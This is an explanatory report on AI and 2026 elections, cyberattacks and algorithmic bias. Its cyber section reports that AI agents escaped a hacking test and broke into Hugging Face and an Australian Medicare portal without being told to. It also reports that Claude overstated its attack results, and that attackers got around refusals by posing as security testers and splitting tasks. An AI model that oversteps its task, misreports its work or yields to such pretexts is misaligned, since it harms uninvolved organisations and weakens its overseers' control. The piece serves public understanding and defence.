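A chatbot writes an answer by predicting which words are likely to come next, which can produce plausible but false statements. Many chatbots also search the web, and the pages they find can be out of date. These errors matter more as more people rely on chatbots. About half of US adults now use them, up from a third in 2024, according to a June 2026 Pew survey described in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026).

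Chatbots are fairly good at rejecting well-known falsehoods. In August 2026, reporters for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all of them corrected the premise. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that no model affirmed misleading claims about US elections more than 4% of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of them and Google's Gemini to 18%.

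Chatbots do much worse on ordinary details. Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In another audit, reported by CyberScoop, ChatGPT left candidates off its lists for governor primaries 88.9% of the time. A voter who sees such a list may conclude that nobody else is running.

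The difference probably arises because fact-checkers have written a lot about famous falsehoods and very little about minor candidates. An answer that is right overall can also contain a false detail. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. In one, Claude correctly explained why one bribed election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

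It is hard to tell whether chatbots are becoming more accurate. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of NewsGuard's news tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The 2026 results on known falsehoods look better, but they come from different tests.

### Imitations of real people

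A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, recording or video of someone doing or saying something they did not. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes one in which Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator, appeared to say that he had only ever seen a farm on Instagram. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee made another, in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, appeared to read out social media posts he had written years earlier. The committee defended the advert by saying that the words were his own.

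AI can imitate both a politician's face and arguments. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* reports an experiment in which a language model answered questions from the BBC's *Question Time* in the manner of the programme's guests. A representative sample of 948 British people rated the imitations as more authentic than the guests' actual answers.

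Private individuals have less opportunity to correct a fake, and the dead cannot correct one at all. After immigration agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, people posted invented criminal records and a false video of Good driving into an agent. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* adds that news media and at least one US lawmaker circulated an AI-generated picture of Pretti on his knees with a gun to his head. These fakes damaged the public record of the two killings, whether or not they changed any votes.

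### Which parts of a campaign AI makes cheaper

Suppose a propagandist wants Americans to believe that millions of ineligible people are registered to vote. The claim has to go through five stages: production, targeting, distribution, belief and action.

AI mainly makes misinformation easier to produce. Every image, video and audio tool in the Brennan Center's tests produced convincing fakes, including a government memo on official-looking letterhead that reported millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were easy to get around. A tool from Runway, a video and image company, replaced the ballots in a picture of ballot tampering with ordinary mail, but Gemini put the ballots back when the testers asked. Ahmed found some improvement by October 2026, when ChatGPT answered such requests with cartoons, but Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images.

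AI can also tailor the memo's message to farmers or students in seconds. This may not help the propagandist much, since *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Distributing misinformation is still expensive. AI can help a little by varying each post until some versions get past moderators, as the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen explains in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). But a new account has no followers, so a propagandist must buy an audience or use someone else's. In 2026, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false stories for small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of the stories before OpenAI stopped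 the operation. The advertising agency that used Claude to fill fake news sites had no legitimate outlets to publish its stories, and it attracted few readers.

At the fourth stage, belief, AI can hold a conversation with each reader, which used to require paying a person. AI helps least with action, since someone who believes the memo may still vote as before. The exception is a message that gives instructions, such as the 2024 robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting. The calls reached up to 20,000 voters, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

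### How persuasive chatbots are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models set up to change their mind, and then rated it again. A control group had no such conversation. Talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

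Model size and personal information about the participant mattered less than many people had feared. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, and personal information added less than 1. Training for persuasion had a larger effect. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore have a persuasive chatbot without going through a company that might block its misuse.

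The instruction that moved opinions most was to give facts and evidence. It moved them by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. It also made some models less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims by GPT-4o's March 2025 version were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

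However, when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suggests in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot that needs many facts ends up using bad ones.

Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The conversations increased support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Political advertising, by a realistic estimate, shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

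Lin's team found larger effects, of about 10 points, in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*. One plausible reason is that Americans already had very firm opinions of Trump and Harris. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts. Nature's press release notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, which people targeted by a covert campaign often don't know.

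AI can also beat skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested AI against opponents including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Its main advantage was volume. It sent an average of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, AI tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

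Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive. This is worrying because it means a chatbot's honesty depends on whoever builds or instructs it, and its audience is unlikely to notice when it is dishonest.

The effects fade considerably. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 experiments, and about a third of the effect on American voters remained in the Harris and Trump experiment. In the 2026 study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

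### Talking people out of false beliefs

The same persuasive skill can correct misinformation. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had a chatbot present evidence against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. But language models also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs in a later study led by Costello, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper.

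Charities can also use AI to persuade people. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised their donations by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that conversations in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics were less persuasive when people thought the model was politically biased. This limits AI debunking most among the people who may need it, such as partisans who already suspect technology companies of taking sides.

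In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* found that a general warning about AI lowered trust in AI-generated information overall but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. Correcting the article's content afterwards did reduce its influence, and combining the warning with the correction eliminated it. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested more specific warnings, in which AI explained election rumours to people in articles or conversations.

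### Whether demand limits the damage

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. False stories were already free and plentiful, yet most people in wealthy democracies read very few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions did most of the reading. Their attention is limited, so if they can already find as many false stories as they want, doubling the supply will not double how many they read.

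They applied the same reasoning to quality. Most people would never see the more convincing fakes, and AI can improve reliable journalism too. Because reliable news is so much more common, they estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that politicians' own willingness to mislead had mattered far more than AI in the 2024 elections, and the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered the results. Simon and Altay also note that political campaigns have little effect in general. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidates Americans chose in general elections. When researchers removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and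 Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election, they detected no change in turnout or in opinions of the candidates.

The 2026 US midterms were a harder test because campaigns used AI much more. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found only $50,000 of spending on AI-generated adverts in the 2024 cycle. For 2026 it estimates at least $187 million, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Many of the adverts did not disclose that they used AI, according to the project's researchers in Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026).

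Strategists told KPBS's reporter that the adverts had not been decisive, and one suggested that many were too absurd to persuade anyone. Their judgement is reasonable, but it is weak evidence, because the president's party usually does badly in midterms and its candidates might have lost by more without the adverts. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see them. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argues that the alarm of 2024 rested on very little evidence, and much of the reassurance about 2026 does too.

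Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument is weakest on two issues that they chose not to examine in detail. The first is accidental error. They saw no clear way for chatbots' mistakes to become a significant risk to society, but chatbots have since become a common source of information. A voter who asks a chatbot who is on the ballot does not want misinformation, so low demand for misinformation does not protect that voter from the chatbot's mistakes. The second is the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with many people before misleading them, which the three researchers called entirely speculative. The Iran-focused operation that imitated an activist in live conversations with his contacts has since done something similar on a small scale.

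Fakes may also do harm by making people doubt what is true. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports this worry among experts, and 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. Politicians can exploit this doubt by dismissing genuine recordings as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Simon and colleagues reply that politicians did this before generative AI, and that whether anyone believes them probably depends on partisanship. Still, Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway relies on a loss of trust, which measurements of votes would miss.

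### From a conversation to a vote

Some arithmetic makes it easier to reconcile the laboratory results with the election results. Two hypothetical elections each have a million voters and two candidates. In the first, a campaign runs persuasive chatbots a month before the vote. In the second, the chatbots people already use favour one candidate up to election day.

| Step | Campaign's chatbots | Slanted popular chatbots | Where the number comes from |
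|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Assumed |
| Voters who use chatbots to research the election | 90,000 | 90,000 | 9% of respondents in a US survey planned to |
| Those who have a conversation favouring one candidate | 9,000 | 90,000 | Assumed: 10% and 100% |
| Those who switch to that candidate at once | 270 | 2,700 | 3-point effect on American voters; assumes that each point means one person in 100 switches |
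| Those who have still switched on election day | 90 | 2,700 | One third left after a month; no fading assumed for the slanted chatbots |
| Change in the margin between the candidates | 180 | 5,400 | Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other |

The 9% comes from a Rainey Center survey in CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* In another survey, one voter in five planned to use AI to look into a race. Using that share instead of 9% would more than double both results. A 10-point effect like the one in Canada and Poland would more than triple them.

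The campaign's chatbots have a larger initial effect than most advertising, but they change the margin by less than 0.02% of the vote because so few people talk to them and most of those who change their minds change back. Real campaigns would probably do worse. Participants in the 2026 experiments were paid, and they talked about politics for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would do unpaid with a stranger's chatbot. Rival campaigns could also use chatbots, which would cancel some of the effect.

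The slanted chatbots change the margin by about half a percentage point, enough to decide a very close election, because they already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. An accidental political lean could have the same effect if it influenced enough conversations. The example assumes that every conversation is as persuasive as one in which the chatbot is openly trying to win an argument, so 5,400 is probably too high for a subtle lean.

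### Coordinated AI personas

Propagandists might also use AI agents to join the audience they want to reach. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in the journal Science in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of groups of AI agents that would pose as ordinary people on social media. Each agent would keep the same identity and remember past conversations. The group would work towards a shared aim with little human supervision, and adapt as people responded.

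One person could run 50 AI agents that join a town's online forum, talk about roadworks and football for months, and then begin to express the same political opinion in different words. The agents could look like 50 independent neighbours, and people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Because their wording and posting times vary, the agents would also get past software that looks for copied messages or accounts acting in unison.

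Human-run operations have had trouble reaching people. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held such campaigns back. But cheaper accounts alone would not have solved the Russian campaign's reach problem. The agents would have to win acceptance in communities that people already visit, so their talk about football and roadworks matters more than the number of accounts.

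Most of the abilities a group of AI agents would need to sway a community already exist separately. Chatbots can persuade and imitate, and OpenAI's agents coordinated for days on their own message board in 2026. There is no documented case of such a group changing the opinions of a real community. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward. A successful group would also be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring.

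Propagandists can also target AI models instead of people. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that attract few human readers, apparently so that AI companies' software will collect them as training data. A model trained on these articles can repeat their claims to people who would never have visited the sites. The 2026 tests suggest that this has not worked well for prominent Russian claims, which chatbots usually reject. It could work better for obscure claims that no fact-checker has examined.

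Coordinated AI agents could do damage without persuading anyone. Thousands of them could send abuse to a journalist or a local election official, adjusting it to each reply, until the target left public life. Low demand for misinformation would not protect the targets, because the agents would send them messages they had not chosen to read.

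## Cyberattacks: whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

Low demand limits misinformation but not hacking, because a cyberattack can succeed without changing anyone's mind. The outcome depends on whether an attacker finds a weakness in a computer system before its owner repairs it, and AI speeds up both the search and the repair.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the owner doesn't allow. An exploit is a program or technique that uses the flaw, and a patch is an update that fixes it. Defenders and attackers both look for flaws by reading code, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess. Defenders often build exploits too, because a working exploit shows that a flaw is dangerous. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser,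 and the model also developed many exploits.

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, encryption software that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model's exploit would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The software now has a patch, but a thief who found the flaw first could have used the same exploit to rob the bank's customers.

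Some people take money for both attacking systems and helping to defend them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two of their victims through HackerOne, a service companies use to reward people for reporting security flaws.

### How people and AI divide the work of an attack

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations. They included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, sets out who did what at each stage:

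| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Exploring | Listed the targets' systems and looked for weak points, at several organisations at once | Gave the initial instructions |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, then wrote and tested an exploit; one example took one to four hours | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack, in two to ten minutes |
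| Moving deeper | Collected passwords and tested which systems they opened | Approved the use of stolen passwords |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value; one example took two to six hours | Approved what to take, in five to 20 minutes |
| Handing over | Wrote records so that the work could continue later | Apparently passed the access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. That figure is weak evidence of who supplied the expertise, because the group had already built the software that divided the operation into tasks and tracked them. The operation mostly used ordinary security tools that anyone can download, which suggests that other groups could copy the method without inventing much.

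Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got around this by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and by dividing the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. The lie was plausible because security firms make such requests every day for defensive work.

Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its results, such as by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. People therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks in 2025.

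### From state spies to students and lone criminals

The theft of Mexican government records involved more human work. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the attacker combined manual techniques with automation. The attacker broke into nine agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, though ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* counts at least ten. The federal tax authority was the first target. The attacker sent Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts, asking it to analyse flaws, write attack programs and produce reports, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help analyse the stolen data.

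*Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, by the security writer Schneier, quotes researchers who found that Claude at first objected to the attacker's malicious intent, but then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. The attacker may have been one person or, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, a small group. Either way, very few people took 195 million tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so these figures are not counts of individual victims. The stolen data also included voter records and government employees' login details, according to Claims Journal (2026).

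By 2026 several kinds of attacker were delegating most of their work to AI. Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen.

The Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations included two undergraduates. Its AI agents kept searching for flaws while the members were away, and the group took student data from an education company and citizens' addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news media and think tanks, and obtained about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist ran the campaign for a month using AI access stolen from paying customers, who would have received the bills and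 been the first suspects.

AI mainly made criminals faster. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

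A Russian espionage group used AI agents to test whether security products recognised its malicious programs, and to rewrite any that were recognised until the products no longer reacted. Defenders used to create extra work for attackers each time they learned to recognise a tool. Anthropic argues that automation now shifts this burden back to the defenders, at least in theory.

These cases cannot show how common AI-run attacks are. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, can observe only the use of its own models, and sells security products, so it benefits from concern about attacks. But the attackers did not use its strongest models for hacking, so the cases probably understate what a criminal could do with the best AI.

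The amount of stolen data is also a poor measure of AI's contribution. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists large Australian breaches from before AI agents could carry out such attacks, including a 2022 breach that exposed data on about 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank. Better evidence of AI's contribution is that attacks now take hours and that a student or a single activist can run several at once.

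### Breaches with no human attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. They had escaped from a test of the maximum hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence agency.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agents entered its systems through the software that processes uploaded data, collected passwords and spread through several groups of internal computers over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets, but the company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. Its investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing whose AI had caused them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*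 (2026) reported that OpenAI did not identify its own models as the source until five days after the disclosure.

AI helped the defence as well. An automated system that sorts security alerts detected the intrusion, and AI agents then analysed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. But the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to help, because the investigators had to submit real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Safeguards against misuse had not stopped the attack, and they slowed the investigation until the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

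OpenAI, which had started the attack, also did not notice it until well after Hugging Face had contained it, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

An OpenAI agent had broken into a government website a month earlier. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent was researching medical spending and tried but failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the agent ran commands on the server without a password, read some internal program files and left a small test file behind.

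OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor". The slow response is more worrying than the damage. The government did not detect the breach. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, almost 12 weeks after it happened. The company emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. They did not confirm the flaw until 15 September.

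Both breaches were malfunctions rather than cyber misuse, because people chose the tasks but not the victims. This matters for defence because organisations usually decide how much security they need by asking who would want to attack them. A criminal would have had little reason to break into an old portal of mostly public statistics, but the agent had a reason because it was looking for an answer.

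### What defenders have gained

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first, about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had equally capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

In the first month or so, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated as serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The model's uses in defence go beyond reading code, as a partner bank used it to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

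Repair was much slower than discovery. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By 22 May, Anthropic reported these results:

- The model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws.
- People had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were serious.
- Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had patched 75.

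The share of flaws patched, 14%, is low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some repair flaws without announcing it. But many maintainers are also volunteers who already had too much work. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies repairing their own code did better, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model.

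A more ambitious approach is to prove that a program has no flaws of certain kinds. Formal verification does this with a mathematical proof, checked by another program, that covers every input within stated limits, whereas testing covers only some inputs. Formal verification has been too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years. AI that can prove mathematical theorems could lower that cost.

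Such a proof covers only the property someone has written down. For example, proving that a program never crashes from a memory error does not stop a thief from logging in with an employee's real password. Anthropic found that most of the ShinyHunters affiliates' intrusions started with stolen login details.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

A program can also run exactly as intended and still be insecure if the mathematics behind its encryption is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses of this kind on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement published by OpenAI, the companies say that they found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses had always existed. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

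The disclosure is good evidence that AI can give defenders a warning they would not otherwise have had, but it is unclear how much time they have. Two companies made such discoveries independently, so a third might too. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies replied in effect that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

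New encryption also cannot protect data that spies have already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that intelligence agencies collect encrypted data they cannot yet read and store it until they can. An ordinary patch does not recover stolen records either, but here a theft that seemed harmless may become damaging years later.

Post-quantum encryption may also need to be replaced. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic published a separate finding about the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the finding does not break the standards in practice, but made the company somewhat less confident in them over the long run. Experts still advise organisations to switch, and to build systems that let them change the encryption again without rebuilding everything else.

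Organisations have very different deadlines. US federal agencies have until 2030, and the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, wants organisations with valuable data or critical systems to complete their most urgent work by the start of 2031. That is more than three years after the two AI companies expect to finish. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Free Press Journal that organisations short of resources may not move fast enough.

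### What happens when both sides improve

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of invasions and cyberattacks to study how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. They concluded that extra investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. AI that helps both sides find software flaws has much the same effect as extra investment.

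A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose attackers and defenders each have the same independent chance, p, of finding any given flaw in a program. Attackers can use a flaw if they find it and defenders have not repaired it. If defenders repair every flaw they find, the chance that attackers can use a given flaw is p × (1 − p). If defenders repair only half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the chance rises to p × (1 − p/2).

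| Each side's chance of finding a flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In this model, if defenders repair every flaw they find before attackers use it, better AI helps attackers at first, because they find many flaws that defenders have missed. Later it helps defenders, because few flaws remain that only attackers know about. But if defenders repair only half of the flaws they find, each improvement in AI gives attackers more flaws to use. Defenders benefit in the end only if they repair more than half in time.

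That is why the slow repairs matter so much. Anthropic now says that checking, reporting and patching flaws limit progress, whereas in 2019 it was natural to treat finding them as the hard part. It expects a dangerous interim period before software becomes much safer. We cannot determine which column of the table applies from its figure of 14% patched, because many patches were still pending.

Even the best case in the table is not entirely safe, since an attacker may need only one flaw. An average of one usable flaw means about a 63% chance of at least one. Defenders still need other protections, such as keeping systems separate so that one break-in does not expose them all.

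The calculation assumes that both sides have equally good AI and that the number of flaws is fixed. Restricted access gives defenders an advantage as long as rival models remain weaker, but safeguards can put defenders at a disadvantage, as Hugging Face discovered. New software, including AI-written code, also brings new flaws, although companies can use AI to catch more of them before release. A limited supply of flaws does not help against the Russian group's method, because there is no obvious limit to how many times AI can rewrite a malicious program.

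### Days to exploit and days to patch

A patch protects everyone who installs it, but attackers can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw it fixed, then attack anyone who has not updated. Anthropic describes criminals racing to do this.

An organisation is exposed if it takes longer to install a patch than attackers take to build an exploit from it. In the invented example below, attackers need 20 days to build the exploit without AI and 2 days with it. A bank uses AI to test updates and installs them much faster. A hospital gets a little faster, and a small clinic with no technical staff doesn't get any faster.

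| Organisation | Days to install, before AI | Days exposed, before AI | Days to install, with AI | Days exposed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 25 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Hospital | 60 | 40 | 50 | 48 |
| Small clinic | 90 | 70 | 90 | 88 |

The hospital installs patches ten days sooner but is still worse off, because attackers have become 18 days faster. An organisation ends up safer only if it speeds up by more than attackers do, or if it always patches before they attack. The same AI therefore makes the bank safer while leaving the hospital more exposed, even if neither does anything wrong.

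The difference grows with the number of patches. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic. If the hospital had five patches to install instead of one, its total exposure with AI would rise from 48 days to 240, counting each flaw's days separately, while the bank's would remain at zero. The hospital would still be safer in the long run if it eventually installed all five, because attackers might have found those flaws anyway.

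Hospitals have reasons to be slow to update their systems, because they cannot easily switch off machines that patients depend on and a failed update could be more dangerous than a delayed one. In AAP's *Medical network hack further erodes trust for patients*, Australian security expert Alastair MacGibbon says the sector's networks are often outdated and offer criminals many places to attack. The sensitivity of health data also gives criminals more leverage when they demand money. The problem extends beyond health care. In November 2026 the NCSC warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that can find old weaknesses, and that AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure could come within two years.

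Small organisations can avoid some of the delay by renting software from a large provider that installs patches for all its customers at once. A clinic that does this could be as well protected as the bank, but it also depends on the provider's security. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

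## Bias: how automated decisions come to discriminate

A program can run exactly as designed and still discriminate, so there may be no bug to fix. The cause is often people's choices about which data to train it on, what it should predict and where to use it.

Programs that score people usually learn from past cases. Developers supply the cases, each with an outcome called a label, and the program finds patterns that predict the label. For a lender, the label might be whether a past borrower repaid.

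### Missing people and biased labels

If the examples a program learns from include few people from some group, it tends to make more mistakes about that group. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed this in 2018 with three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

A year later NIST reported that many face recognition programs mistook two different people for the same person 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. Some programs developed in Asia did not have this problem with Asian faces, which suggests the training data were at least partly responsible. Developers have since changed their programs, so these tests are better evidence of how the bias arises than of how large it is now.

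Collecting more data does not help if the labels record biased decisions. An employer may want a program that finds good workers but have records only of the people its recruiters hired. If the recruiters preferred men, a program that predicts their choices accurately will prefer men too. Amazon abandoned a tool for ranking candidates after finding that it favoured men, as Duffy recalled in *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday’s hiring tech* (2025). Deleting applicants' sex from the records may not solve the problem, because a program can infer sex from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

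### A health programme that predicted cost instead of need

Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they predict something easier to measure. The best-known example of the harm this can do comes from American health care. Hospitals offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and because places are limited, many use software to rank patients by risk. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used program and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

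The program predicted each patient's future medical costs, which are usually higher for sicker people. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on white patients who were just as ill.

Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist regularly and receives $9,000 of care a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and receives $6,000. If a hospital uses a program's cost predictions to decide who gets extra help, it will favor the first person, who already gets more care, even if the predictions are perfect.

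Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias. Hospitals and insurers applied the software to 70 million patients a year, according to *dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of SCAN Health Plan slides about the study. The evidence came from a single academic medical centre, so the bias may have been larger or smaller elsewhere.

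*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the program would have passed an ordinary accuracy check because it predicted cost well. The mistake was to treat cost as a measure of need.

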